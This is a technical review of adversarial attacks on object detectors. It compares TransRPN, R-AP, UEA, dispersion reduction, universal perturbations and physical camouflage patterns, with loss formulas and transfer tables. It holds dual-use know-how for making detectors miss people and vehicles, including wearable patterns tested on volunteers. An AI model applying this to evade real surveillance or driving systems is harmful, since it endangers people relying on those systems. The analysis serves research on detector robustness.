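TransRPN allows a root-mean-square distortion of up to 15, whereas R-AP's 210 steps could produce at most 4.7 on a 1000 × 600 photograph. Comparing their published scores directly would therefore favor TransRPN. Li and colleagues provide fairer evidence in tests that change the loss within TransRPN.

### Results on nine detectors

Li and colleagues tested TransRPN on 1,000 random images from the COCO validation set. They computed perturbations on four RPNs with their backbones and applied each to four Faster R-CNN detectors (FR), three SSDs and two versions of YOLO. The table gives mAP (%) at the 0.5 threshold. "MN" stands for MobileNet, which is also the backbone of both YOLO detectors.

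| Perturbation from | FR VGG16 | FR ResNet-50 | FR ResNet-101 | FR ResNet-152 | SSD VGG16 | SSD ResNet-50 | SSD MN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 58 | 62 | 63 | 41 | 42 | 34 | 37 | 40 |
| Random noise | 45 | 55 | 60 | 61 | 39 | 41 | 33 | 35 | 38 |
| VGG16 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| ResNet-50 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 21 | 31 | 23 | 16 | 17 |
| ResNet-101 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 21 | 31 | 23 | 17 | 19 |
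| ResNet-152 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 31 | 23 | 15 | 17 |

A perturbation from the VGG16 surrogate cuts the mAP of the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN from 58% to 2%. Across the 12 pairs of Faster R-CNN detectors in which the surrogate and the target differ, mAP falls by 54 points on average, about 94% of the white-box drop. R-AP retained only about 17% of its white-box drop on the same four backbones. Noise with the same limit lowers the mAP of these detectors by only 2 or 3 points.

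Single-stage detectors have no RPN, but the perturbation from the VGG16 surrogate still cuts YOLOv3's score from 40% to 5% and the VGG16 SSD's from 41% to 6%. The ResNet-50 SSD is the most resistant, falling from 42% to 16%. The ResNet perturbations are much less effective, reducing the average score of the five single-stage detectors from 38.8% to between 21% and 22%, compared with 8.4% for the VGG16 perturbation. The ResNet-50 SSD still scores 31% under the perturbation from the ResNet-50 surrogate, so in this case a backbone of the same architecture gave the attacker no advantage.

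Li and colleagues suggest that the residual blocks and skip connections of a ResNet make its gradients generalise less well, but they can't test this properly with only one surrogate that isn't a ResNet. The gap between ResNet and other surrogates is much smaller for dispersion reduction (DR), an earlier attack that flattens one feature map of an image classifier. *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Lu, Jia and colleagues, 2019) reports that DR leaves YOLOv3 at 19.8% on COCO with a VGG16 surrogate and 22.7% with ResNet-152, and an SSD at 3.9% and 4.7%. A ResNet can evidently be a good surrogate, so TransRPN's weaker results with ResNets may have more to do with its loss or the layers it uses in them.

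### Replacing the feature loss with output losses

To test how much the loss matters, Li and colleagues also ran the attack with a confidence loss and a shape loss, separately and together. The confidence loss is a sum of log scores, like R-AP's label loss, and the shape loss is the exponential loss used for the background patches.

Either output loss is enough to disable the VGG16 surrogate's own detector, but the feature loss transfers best to the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN. That detector's mAP falls from 58% to 36% with the confidence loss, 22% with the shape loss and 2% with the feature loss.

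The next table extends the comparison to every surrogate. Each value is the average mAP (%) of the eight detectors that did not supply the surrogate. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Loss | VGG16 surrogate | ResNet-50 surrogate | ResNet-101 surrogate | ResNet-152 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 47.1 | 45.8 | 45.3 | 45.1 |
| Random noise | 45.3 | 44.0 | 43.4 | 43.3 |
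| Confidence | 36.4 | 40.1 | 38.1 | 38.3 |
| Shape | 28.4 | 36.5 | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| Confidence + shape | 36.6 | 40.1 | 38.1 | 38.1 |
| Confidence + feature | 14.8 | 26.6 | 31.8 | 32.9 |
| Shape + feature | 8.8 | 22.9 | 24.3 | 24.6 |
| Feature | 6.4 | 14.9 | 15.4 | 14.8 |

The feature loss transfers best from all four surrogates, and the shape loss always transfers better than the confidence loss. An output loss on a ResNet surrogate is nearly useless against single-stage detectors. With the confidence loss on ResNet-50, all five of these detectors get the same rounded scores as they do under random noise.

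Li and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. The output losses target the RPN's final predictions, so the perturbation is likely to fit the surrogate's RPN too closely. One way to picture this is that the RPN's last layers combine features using weights specific to that network. To lower a score, the attack only has to change the features that carry a large weight, and another detector may rely on different ones. The feature loss disturbs the whole pattern of features, however the later layers weight them.

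Ding and colleagues similarly argue that many detectors have the same or similar backbones but differ greatly in the parts that follow, and that attacks on a model's output overfit to that model's structure.

Part of the feature loss's advantage could come from extra distortion, even though the limit per pixel is the same. Because VGG16 has a small receptive field, pixels far from every object have no gradient under the output losses, and the sign update leaves them unchanged, while the feature loss can give every pixel a gradient. Extra distortion can't be the main reason, though, because output losses on ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 can produce gradients across nearly all of a typical image and still transfer poorly.

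A large pixel limit doesn't guarantee that an attack will work on every detector. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) tests a standard PGD attack on 500 COCO images with a limit of 16. The attack reduced the score of a ResNet-50 detector of the Fast R-CNN family from 33.5% to 0.02%, but one with a MobileNet backbone only fell from 53.7% to 45.0%.

The overfitting explanation is less certain to hold for output losses in general. Ding and colleagues compared several attacks on 2,000 images from PASCAL VOC, adding momentum and random resizing to each attack. TOG follows the gradient of a detector's whole training loss. NRDM increases the distance between clean and altered features, so it is the attack in the comparison most similar to TransRPN. The table gives the average mAP, in per cent, of the seven detectors that did not supply the surrogate.

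| Surrogate | TOG (output loss) | NRDM (feature loss) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 37.3 | 27.2 |
| VFNet, a single-stage detector | 21.5 | 13.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.0 | 14.7 |
| Mask R-CNN | 12.3 | 12.3 |

The feature loss transfers better from the single-stage surrogates but has no advantage with the two-stage ones. On clean images these detectors average about 62%, so TOG's output loss also transfers well from Faster R-CNN. The two output losses that Li and colleagues tested may therefore be particularly weak examples. Both act only on the RPN, while TOG also uses the second stage's loss. Li and colleagues' results are stronger evidence that the feature loss outperforms these two losses than that it outperforms output losses in general.

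### Why mixing the losses weakens the attack

In the ablation, adding an output loss to the feature loss made the attack transfer worse from every surrogate. With VGG16 as the surrogate, the feature loss alone reduced the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN's score to 2%, compared with 8% when the confidence loss was added. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, adding the confidence loss raised the other detectors' average score from 14.8% to 32.9%.

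Li and colleagues explain this by saying that the added loss diverts part of the gradient. The relative sizes of the losses suggest how this could happen. If the features are non-negative, the feature loss can fall by at most 1. Lowering a single proposal's score from 0.9 to 0.01 reduces the confidence loss by 4.5, and the confidence loss is a sum over many proposals. Unless the attacker gives the confidence loss a small weight, it can easily determine much of the update.

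Adding the shape loss to the confidence loss changes the result by at most one point for all 36 combinations of surrogate and target, even though the shape loss alone transfers better than the confidence loss alone. The vanishing gradient of the exponential shape loss could explain both this and a similar result with the background patches, though Li and colleagues don't discuss it.

This account has to fit the finding that adding the shape loss to the feature loss makes the attack transfer worse. The difference is 2.4 points with VGG16 but 8 to 10 with the ResNets, so the shape loss can't be negligible with the ResNets. The difference may arise at the start of the attack, when the feature loss has no gradient. The boxes are still close to the objects then and the gradient of the shape loss has not yet vanished, so the shape loss could determine the first steps.

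Li and colleagues also tried randomly resizing and padding the image at each step, a method that improves transfer between classifiers. They report that it hardly helped, and their table shows that it weakened the attack in some cases. For example, the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN's score under the VGG16 perturbation rose from 2% to 11%. Adding a mixture of optimisation methods to the resizing made little further difference.

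Li and colleagues suggest that detectors are too complex for these methods to help, but random resizing did improve transfer from classifiers to detectors in Lu and colleagues' tests. With a VGG16 surrogate and 20 steps, adding it lowered the mAP of the attacked ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN from 7.8% to 6.4%. The feature loss may be the obstacle. If the attack compares the features of a resized image with those of the original clean image, the features no longer line up, and their cosine similarity falls even without a perturbation. Resizing the clean image in the same way would avoid this, but Li and colleagues don't specify whether they did so.

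### Comparisons with DAG, UEA and DR

Nguyen and colleagues warn that published attack results are hard to compare because studies differ in their detectors, images and metrics. Li and colleagues tried to match the conditions of earlier work, first for UEA (Unified and Efficient Adversary). UEA is a network that Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018) trained to generate a perturbation in a single pass (*Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*). The test uses PASCAL VOC 2007 at 300 × 300 pixels, with a VGG16 Faster R-CNN as the surrogate and a VGG16 SSD300 as the black-box target. The scores are mAP in per cent.

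| Attack | Faster R-CNN | SSD300 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 68 |
| DAG | 5 | 64 |
| UEA | 5 | 20 |
| TransRPN | 4 | 26 |

TransRPN degrades SSD300 far more than DAG does, but less than UEA. Li and colleagues call their result competitive and stress that TransRPN needs no training, while UEA has to train its generator first. That training happens only once, after which UEA takes about 0.01 seconds per image.

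The scores for DAG and UEA match those in Wei and colleagues' paper, and the attacks weren't held to the same distortion limit. UEA's training penalises the distance between the clean and altered images but doesn't cap it. DAG stops as soon as it has changed the label of every proposal it targets, so it would often use much less distortion than TransRPN's limit of 15 allows. This makes DAG's weak transfer hard to interpret.

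The speed comparison is also unfair to DAG. Li and colleagues compare at most 20 steps for TransRPN with 150 to 200 for DAG, a range they take from Wei and colleagues. But Xie and colleagues reported an average of 41 steps for DAG on VGG16, and even the four example images in Wei and colleagues' paper took only 1, 41, 81 and 133 steps.

To compare TransRPN with DR, Li and colleagues ran DR's released code on COCO images at 224 × 224 pixels. The small image size alone lowered the clean score of the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN from 58% to 28%. DR reduced it to 17%, and TransRPN reduced it to 2%. On YOLOv3, DR reduced the score from 18% to 6%, and TransRPN reduced it to 3%. TransRPN reduced the score more than DR on all nine detectors.

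This probably understates what DR can do. In Lu and colleagues' COCO tests, a DR perturbation computed on a VGG16 classifier at the same image size left a ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN at 2.5%. Differences in the detectors and scoring might explain some of the gap between 2.5% and 17%, but that gap is very wide. The number of steps is an unlikely cause. Li and colleagues give 1,000 for DR, while Lu and colleagues used 100 in their main tests and found no loss of transfer when they increased it to 500.

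TransRPN's results also lack an independent check like the one Chow and colleagues provided for R-AP. Nguyen and colleagues list R-AP, UEA and DAG in their tables of attacks but not TransRPN. Ding and colleagues also leave it out of their comparison.

### Segmentation models and Detectron2

Li and colleagues applied the VGG16 perturbations to two instance segmentation models and scored the overlap of the predicted outlines instead of the boxes. Mask R-CNN's score fell from 54% to 2% at the 0.5 threshold, and that of YOLACT, which has no RPN, fell from 49% to 7%. The combined R-AP perturbation had lowered a Mask R-CNN's score less, from 60.3% to 43.6%, though with less distortion and a different implementation.

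In their last test, Li and colleagues attacked what they call a "real-world API" from Facebook. This was Detectron2, an open-source library, and they selected its Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and a feature pyramid. The result is therefore evidence that the attack transfers to one more public two-stage model, not to a closed commercial service.

They didn't score Detectron2 against human annotations either, but against its own predictions on the clean images. A prediction on the attacked image counted as correct if its IoU with the matching clean one exceeded 0.5. Detectron2 therefore scores 100% on clean images by definition, even where it is wrong. On the attacked images, its accuracy was 0 for both boxes and outlines. Essentially none of the original predictions remained, but this accuracy can't be compared with the mAP figures for the other models.

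Lu and colleagues likewise scored Google Cloud Vision, an actual closed service, against its own predictions on clean images. On 100 images, DR with a VGG16 surrogate lowered the service's object detection mAP from 100 to 32.9.

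## One perturbation for many images, and patterns on real objects

R-AP, the background patches and TransRPN all need a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is a pattern that the attacker computes once and then adds to any image, including images not used to compute it. Altering a new image then takes one addition instead of many gradient steps.

A per-image attack minimises a loss $L(x+v)$ separately for each image $x$. A universal attack looks for one perturbation $v$ that solves

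$$\min_v \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[L(x+v)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

At the same limit $\epsilon$, the best universal perturbation can't do more damage on average than the best per-image ones, because the universal pattern is also an allowed perturbation for each image. Universal attacks therefore tend to need more distortion to do the same damage.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the original method, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues developed for image classifiers. The attacker adds the current $v$ to a training image, runs an ordinary per-image attack to find a further change, adds that change to $v$, brings $v$ back within the limit and moves on to the next image. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) collects results in which this method fools five classifiers on 78% to 93% of images.

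### Why "object or background" is a convenient target

DAG has to pick a wrong class for every object it attacks. This makes a universal perturbation harder to find, because the same pixels may cover a dog in one photograph and a bus in the next. Turning dogs into buses and buses into cats may require opposite changes to those pixels, in which case the gradients partly cancel. An attack that only has to turn objects into background has the same target for every object in every image. The RPN also applies the same weights at every position, so a texture that lowers objectness in one part of an image has a fair chance of doing so elsewhere.

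An attacker can get much of this benefit without an RPN. *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) adapts an attack called U-DOS (Universal Dense Object Suppression), which is meant to make a detector miss objects in most images. The adapted version minimises the sum of the detector's class confidences, so it doesn't need a wrong class for each object either. The original U-DOS also raised the probability of the background class, but the 2021 paper drops that term because some detectors have no such class. An RPN always separates objects from background, so an attacker can use a loss on that decision against any detector with an RPN.

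### G-UAP

In *G-UAP*, Wu, Huang and Gao (2019) attacked the RPN with one perturbation for many images. The perturbation makes the RPN classify foreground as background. The method doesn't require an adversarial label for each proposal or the number of objects in an image.

A simple loss shows how this can work. It is an illustration of the idea, not a formula from the paper. Write $s_j(x+v)$ for the objectness score of anchor $j$ on the altered image, and minimise

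$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[-\sum_j \log\big(1 - s_j(x+v)\big)\Big].$$

The gradient with respect to an anchor's logit is $s_j$, as with the alternative to R-AP's label loss, so an anchor on a dog with a score of 0.95 has 95 times the weight of a background anchor with a score of 0.01. Because the loss concentrates on the anchors that the RPN currently scores as objects, the attacker needs neither class labels nor ground-truth boxes.

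Because the region proposal network selects proposals by rank, the pattern still has to either push object scores below those of enough background boxes or disrupt detection through the backbone features.

The abstract of *G-UAP* reports that the method was effective on three detectors and two datasets, and that its perturbations transferred. Good transfer would not show that the RPN loss is responsible, because universal perturbations made without any RPN can also damage a Faster R-CNN.

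### A universal perturbation learned from classifiers

In *Towards Cross-task Universal Perturbation against Black-box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) trained their perturbations entirely on image classifiers. A generator network turns random noise into a pattern, which the method scales to a limit of 20 out of 255 and adds to ImageNet photographs. Training adjusts the generator so that a classifier assigns each photograph its least likely label. The classifiers were DenseNet-169, VGG16 and VGG19, and the number of ImageNet classes in the training images varied from 10 to 1,000.

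The pattern is smaller than the detectors' input images, so the researchers either stretched it to fit or tiled it. Despite the paper's title, they tested it on PASCAL VOC and COCO, not on driving scenes. The table summarises the 18 combinations of classifier and training set for a ResNet generator. The values are drops in mAP, in percentage points, with averages calculated from the published scores.

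| Pattern | Faster R-CNN on VOC, average | Faster R-CNN on VOC, largest | YOLOv3 on COCO, average | YOLOv3 on COCO, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched | 26.5 | 33.2 | 18.6 | 23.4 |
| Tiled | 37.9 | 45.4 | 24.3 | 30.9 |

The strongest pattern lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 69.5% to 24.1%, a relative drop of 65%, and YOLOv3's from 40.9% to 10.0%, a relative drop of 76%. The test images differ, so these results don't show that YOLOv3 is more vulnerable. But YOLOv3 has no RPN, so the pattern evidently doesn't depend on one.

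With this generator, tiling did more damage than stretching in all 36 comparisons. Tiling keeps the pattern's details the same size, whereas stretching enlarges them. The result fits Chow and colleagues' finding that R-AP loses most of its effect when the attacked image is resized.

A second generator, with a recursive U-Net architecture, produced tiled patterns that lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by the same 34.7 points for all six training sets, whether the classifier was DenseNet-169 or VGG16. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the recursive architecture is the reason. The identical scores suggest that the generator produced practically the same pattern each time. If so, a pattern that depended little on the classifier still halved the detector's mAP, and some of the damage may come from covering an image with a strong, repetitive texture. The paper has no control using an unoptimised texture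 of equal strength, which would test this.

The distortion is also large. A limit of 20 allows a PSNR as low as 22.1 dB, compared with about 61 dB for DAG's per-image perturbations on VGG16. Testing whether a loss on the RPN makes a better universal perturbation than a classifier's loss would require training one pattern with each, on the same images and with the same limit.

### Universal Physical Camouflage

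A pattern on a real object has to work from many distances and angles and in different lighting. ShapeShifter produced such a pattern for one stop sign. In *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (UPC), Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019) wanted a pattern that works on every member of a category, mainly people. Like G-UAP, which Huang and Gao also worked on, UPC includes a loss on the RPN.

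The patterns appear on clothing and accessories. They are plainly visible, but a constraint keeps them close to a natural picture so that they pass for a printed design. During optimisation, the method simulates changes in the camera and lighting, and how the patterns stretch and become partly covered as the body moves.

Write $s_i$ for the score of proposal $i$, $\vec d_i$ for its box coordinates, $y$ for the score that stands for background and $\Delta\vec d_i$ for a preset wrong box. The RPN term is an average over all proposals:

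$$L_{\text{rpn}} = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\mathcal{L}(s_i, y) + s_i\,\big\|\vec d_i - \Delta\vec d_i\big\|_1\Big].$$

The first part is the distance between the proposal's score and the background score, so minimising it makes the RPN score objects as background. The second part moves the proposal's box towards the wrong box, more strongly when the score is high.

The weighting replaces R-AP's selection rule. In the earlier example, R-AP attacked a dog's proposal at full strength until its score fell to 0.4, then stopped attacking it. In UPC, a fall from 0.95 to 0.39 reduces the pull on the box to 41% of its earlier strength, and the pull never stops abruptly. Background proposals with scores near zero have almost no influence, which makes sense because the RPN is unlikely to pass them on. The pull on each coordinate is the same however far the box is from its target, so the box part of the loss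 can't produce the very large gradients of R-AP's shape loss.

Because the box part is weighted by the score, the attack can also reduce it by lowering the score. If a proposal's coordinates differ from their targets by 4 in total, in whatever units the method uses, lowering the score by 0.1 reduces the box part by 0.4 without moving the box. This reduction grows with the distance. If the software differentiates the formula as written, the box part may well push scores down harder than the score part does.

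### Combining the RPN term with losses on the second stage

UPC's full objective is

$$L_{\text{rpn}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{reg}} + L_{\text{tv}}.$$

$L_{\text{cls}}$ lowers the second stage's confidence in the true class and can raise its confidence in a chosen wrong class, $L_{\text{reg}}$ distorts the final boxes, and $L_{\text{tv}}$ penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The first phase of optimisation sets $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so the RPN term is the only active attack loss. The second phase uses all the attack losses. Huang and colleagues argue that mislabelling a huge number of proposals at once is impractical, so the attack should first reduce the number of good ones. In the second phase they adopt Xie and colleagues' dense sampling of proposals, so that the attack also covers slightly different boxes.

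The two stages' losses partly conflict when the attacker chooses a wrong class as the target. Huang and colleagues picked "dog" and "bird" as the target labels for people. For the detector to report a dog, the RPN has to propose a box around the person, which the RPN loss term is meant to prevent. In the paper's sample video frames, the detector labels people as dogs, so a usable proposal must have reached the second stage, where the attack succeeded by changing its label.

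### How much the RPN term contributes

Huang and colleagues tested the patterns on rendered people in 20 virtual scenes, with 18 camera positions and three lighting levels, for a total of 1,080 images per design. They measured the share of images in which the detector labeled the person correctly with at least 50% confidence. This measure doesn't include IoU, so a box labeled "person" counts as a detection even if it is badly placed, and distorting boxes doesn't count as a success for the attack.

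The next table shows the percentage of people still detected under different versions of the attack with patterns on eight regions of the body. Each version has patterns for a Faster R-CNN with VGG16 and for one with ResNet-101.

| Version | VGG16, standing | VGG16, walking | VGG16, sitting | ResNet-101, standing | ResNet-101, walking | ResNet-101, sitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full UPC | 7 | 4 | 46 | 11 | 6 | 56 |
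| Class loss only | 18 | 6 | 54 | 30 | 16 | 65 |
| All losses, no simulated deformation of the patterns | 66 | 33 | 76 | 73 | 42 | 86 |

Adding the RPN term and the second stage's box loss to the class loss lowers the detection rate by a further 2 to 19 points. This is the closest thing in the paper to an ablation of the RPN term, but it can't separate the effects of the two added losses. The box loss probably matters less, because the detection rate ignores how well boxes fit, though this loss could still help indirectly.

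The class loss alone hides most standing and walking people. Simulating how patterns deform on a body makes a much larger difference. Without it, the detection rate rises by 29 to 62 percentage points. In Huang and colleagues' table, the VGG16 detector finds 66% of standing people under UPC without this simulation, compared with 18% under the class-only version with it. This contradicts their statement that UPC beats the class-only version with or without the simulation.

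ShapeShifter, which attacks only the second stage's classification and doesn't simulate deformation, is a fairer comparison for the last row. On the VGG16 detector it leaves 70%, 39% and 78% of people detected in the three poses, so UPC's extra loss terms lower detection by 2 to 6 points there. The RPN term may help, but the evidence for a large benefit is weak.

### Tests in virtual scenes and the real world

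Without any pattern, the two detectors find 95% to 99% of the virtual people. With natural pictures in the same eight regions, they still find 93% to 98%, so covering clothes with pictures doesn't explain the attack's effect. The ResNet-101 detector finds 11% of standing people when all eight regions have patterns and 69% when only three do. Sitting people are the hardest to hide because the pose covers some of the patterns.

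Huang and colleagues conclude that darkness weakens the attack because the camera captures the patterns poorly. Their VGG16 results support this. With eight patterns, the detection rate for standing people is 15% in the darkest setting and 2% in the brightest. The ResNet-101 results tend to go the other way, and for sitting people the rate rises from 49% to 62% as the light improves.

The researchers then put the patterns on volunteers and photographed them in six poses. Without patterns, both detectors found every person. With eight patterns, the VGG16 detector found 17% to 35%, depending on the pose, and the ResNet-101 detector found 19% to 35%. Each rate comes from only 54 photographs, 18 at each of three lighting levels, so one photograph changes the rate by almost 2 percentage points. In videos of volunteers walking towards the camera, the detector found a person in 865 of 3,693 frames,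 or 23%. Large viewing angles, long distances and motion blur weakened the attack.

UPC also worked on cars, which are rigid but curved. The detector recognised a car in only 29 of 120 photographs when two vehicles had patterns on their bodywork, compared with all of them without the patterns.

### Transfer to other detectors

For the transfer tests, Huang and colleagues used the virtual walking people with patterns on eight regions. The table gives the percentage of people detected. The VOC surrogates were trained on images from 2007 and 2012. RetinaNet is a single-stage detector with a feature pyramid.

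| Attacked detector | No pattern | Pattern from VGG16 | Pattern from ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG16 (VOC 07+12) | 95 | 4 | 10 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG16 (VOC 07) | 95 | 8 | 11 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 (VOC 07+12) | 99 | 78 | 6 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 (VOC 07) | 99 | 51 | 10 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 (COCO) | 100 | 85 | 78 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-152 (COCO) | 100 | 62 | 43 |
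| Faster R-CNN, MobileNet (COCO) | 99 | 51 | 25 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 (VOC 07) | 98 | 64 | 41 |
| SSD, VGG16 (VOC 07+12) | 75 | 13 | 16 |
| YOLOv2 (COCO) | 100 | 59 | 38 |
| YOLOv3 (COCO) | 100 | 69 | 71 |
| RetinaNet (COCO) | 100 | 72 | 49 |

Patterns transfer almost completely to a Faster R-CNN that has the same backbone architecture but was trained on fewer images. This is an easy form of transfer, however, because the training sets overlap.

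Detectors with an RPN aren't consistently easier to attack. The VGG16 pattern lowers the detection rate by an average of 34 points on the five Faster R-CNNs with other backbones and by about 40 on the four single-stage detectors, while the ResNet-101 pattern lowers it by 64 and 50 points, respectively. Sharing a backbone doesn't consistently make a detector easier to attack either. The VGG16 pattern causes its largest drop outside its own architecture on the VGG16 SSD, which has no RPN, but the ResNet-101 pattern lowers the same SSD's rate by nearly as much. The ResNet-101 pattern also causes a smaller drop on R-FCN, which has a ResNet-101 backbone, than on the MobileNet Faster R-CNN.

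The targets differ in training data as well as design. Without a pattern, the COCO-trained detectors all find every person or nearly every person, while the SSD misses a quarter. The SSD may therefore be less certain about the rendered people and easier to push below the 50% threshold. Huang and colleagues also tested transfer only with patterns from the full attack. Without a test of patterns made with the class loss alone, we can't tell whether the RPN term improves transfer or only strengthens the attack on the surrogate.

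## Whether the proposal network or the backbone carries the attack

TransRPN perturbations computed on one Faster R-CNN disable Faster R-CNNs with other backbones and badly degrade SSD and YOLO, which have no RPN. One explanation is that the perturbations make the RPN fail in each Faster R-CNN, and that the head of a single-stage detector (the layers that output scores and boxes) is similar enough to an RPN to fail in the same way. The other is that different backbones compute similar features, so a perturbation that corrupts one backbone's features also corrupts another's, regardless of which layers follow.

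The answer affects which surrogate model an attacker needs. If the backbone carries the attack, a public image classifier might work as well as a detector with an RPN.

### What each explanation predicts

A linear approximation helps to separate the two. Suppose a small change $\delta$ to the pixels changes the backbone's features by $B\delta$, and a score that the head computes from those features changes by $w^\top B\delta$. The matrix $B$ describes the backbone and the vector $w$ describes which features the head relies on. The surrogate has $B_1$ and $w_1$, and the target has $B_2$ and $w_2$. To lower the surrogate's score, the attacker takes a step $\delta = -\eta B_1^\top w_1$, which changes the target's score by

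$$-\eta\, w_2^\top B_2 B_1^\top w_1.$$

An attack on the surrogate's output therefore transfers well only if the backbones respond to similar pixel patterns and the heads rely on matching features. A feature loss replaces the surrogate's head, $w_1$, with a direction $u$ in feature space that the attacker chooses, but the formula still contains the target's head, $w_2$.

For example, take two detectors with identical backbones, two features and $BB^\top$ equal to the identity matrix. Let $w_1 = (1, 0.2)$ for the surrogate and $w_2 = (0.2, 1)$ for the target. A step of length 1 against the surrogate's output lowers its score by 1.02 but the target's by only 0.39. A step of the same length that reduces both features equally lowers both scores by 0.85. Attacks that use output losses can thus transfer poorly even between identical backbones. Li and colleagues suspected this kind of overfitting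 in TransRPN.

When a feature loss succeeds, it shows that the attacker doesn't need the surrogate's RPN. But the formula also shows that the target may still fail because its own RPN can't cope with the corrupted features. The table lists tests that could distinguish between the explanations.

| Test | Expected if RPNs explain transfer | Expected if backbones explain transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate is a classifier, with no RPN or similar head | Weak transfer | Strong transfer |
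| Same backbone, different kind of head | Weaker transfer | Strong transfer |
| Same kind of head, different backbone | Strong transfer | Weaker transfer |
| Second stage gets clean proposals but attacked features | Most detections return | Most detections stay lost |

TransRPN's loss supports the backbone explanation for the surrogate. With VGG16, the loss uses three backbone maps, the last of which is the RPN's input. The gradient never passes through the RPN's layers, so an attacker could delete the RPN from the trained surrogate and get the same perturbation. The RPN affects the perturbation only through its influence on the backbone's weights during detector training. The second stage also uses the last map, so the attack damages the input to both stages.

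Attacks that use a loss on the RPN's outputs, such as R-AP, involve the RPN's layers and transfer far less well. But as the example shows, that could be because the heads differ, the backbones differ, or both.

### UEA: adding a feature loss to a class loss

UEA, compared earlier with TransRPN, is a generator-based attack by Wei and colleagues. They reasoned that Faster R-CNN and SSD often use the same feature network, so an attack that corrupts the features should defeat both. During training, a second network is trained to distinguish the generator's images from clean ones, which pushes the generator towards changes that are hard to notice.

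Wei and colleagues combine this with a penalty on the size of the change, DAG's class loss and a feature loss:

$$L_{\text{feature}} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\sum_m \left\|A_m \circ (X_m - R_m)\right\|_2\right].$$

Here $X_m$ is a feature map of the altered image, $R_m$ is a random map that stays fixed throughout training, and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. Minimising the loss pulls the features towards a meaningless pattern, whereas TransRPN only pushes them away from their clean values, in no fixed direction. UEA uses two VGG16 maps, taken after Conv3-3 and Conv4-2.

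The weight $A_m$, which comes from the RPN, concentrates the attack on objects. For each pixel, UEA adds up the scores of the proposals that cover it and divides the sum by the total number of proposals, 300. If 60 proposals with an average score of 0.9 cover a pixel on a dog, its weight is 54/300 = 0.18. A background pixel under three proposals with scores of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.002, one-ninetieth as much. The RPN determines where UEA disturbs the features but not how, and any reasonable map of object locations could probably replace it.

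In an ablation, Wei and colleagues trained the generator with the class loss but no feature loss. The attack still worked well on the VGG16 Faster R-CNN but had little effect on SSD300. Adding the feature loss made the attack on SSD300 much stronger and left the result on Faster R-CNN about the same. The feature loss therefore accounts for most of the transfer, as the backbone explanation predicts. They did not train a generator with the feature loss alone, so it is unclear whether the class loss helps transfer, hinders it (as output losses did in TransRPN) or makes no difference.

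UEA transferred about equally well on video frames. On ImageNet VID, a video dataset with 30 object classes, the attack lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 43% to 3% and SSD300's from 50% to 6%. Both detectors use VGG16, so these experiments support the claim that a feature attack transfers between different heads on the same backbone architecture, but they don't test whether it transfers between backbones.

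### Dispersion reduction: attacking detectors through a classifier

DR is a more direct test because its surrogate is an ImageNet classifier, which has no boxes, anchors or objectness scores. Lu and colleagues note that lowering a photograph's contrast makes its objects harder to see. DR does something similar to a feature map by minimising its standard deviation.

Write $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for the values in the map, $\bar a$ for their mean and $\sigma$ for their standard deviation. If a gradient step could act on the features directly, it would move each value towards the mean:

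$$a_i' = a_i - \eta\,\frac{a_i - \bar a}{n\sigma}.$$

A later unit that computes $y = \sum_i w_i a_i$ then changes by

$$\Delta y = -\eta\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, a)}{\sigma}.$$

Moving the features toward their mean lowers the unit's output whenever its weights tend to be large where the features are large. Suppose the features are (0, 0, 6, 2), with a mean of 2, and the attack moves each one halfway to the mean, giving (1, 1, 4, 2). The output of a unit with weights (−1, −1, 2, 0) then drops from 12 to 6.

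Lu and colleagues' conclusion that DR weakens any unit with a large output, whatever the task, is slightly too strong. A unit with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) outputs 8 before and after the attack, because it weights every feature equally. But units that detect a pattern usually respond to contrasts between features, and an RPN's objectness output is probably such a unit. DR could therefore make a target's RPN fail without using any RPN to compute the perturbation.

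Lu and colleagues tried different layers of VGG16 and found that the middle ones worked best. At early layers, the limit on pixel changes keeps the standard deviation from falling much, while at late layers it is already low. They chose Conv3-3, which UEA and TransRPN also use.

They compared DR with attacks on the classifier's label, again using VGG16 as the surrogate and a limit of 16 out of 255. The table gives the mAP left on COCO after each attack, in per cent. The 20-step attack uses a step size of 1, and the others use 4.

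| Attack on the VGG16 classifier | YOLOv3 | RetinaNet | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label loss, 20 steps | 33.5 | 14.7 | 16.8 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Label loss, 100 steps | 21.6 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Label loss with momentum, 100 steps | 19.0 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| DR, 100 steps | 19.8 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

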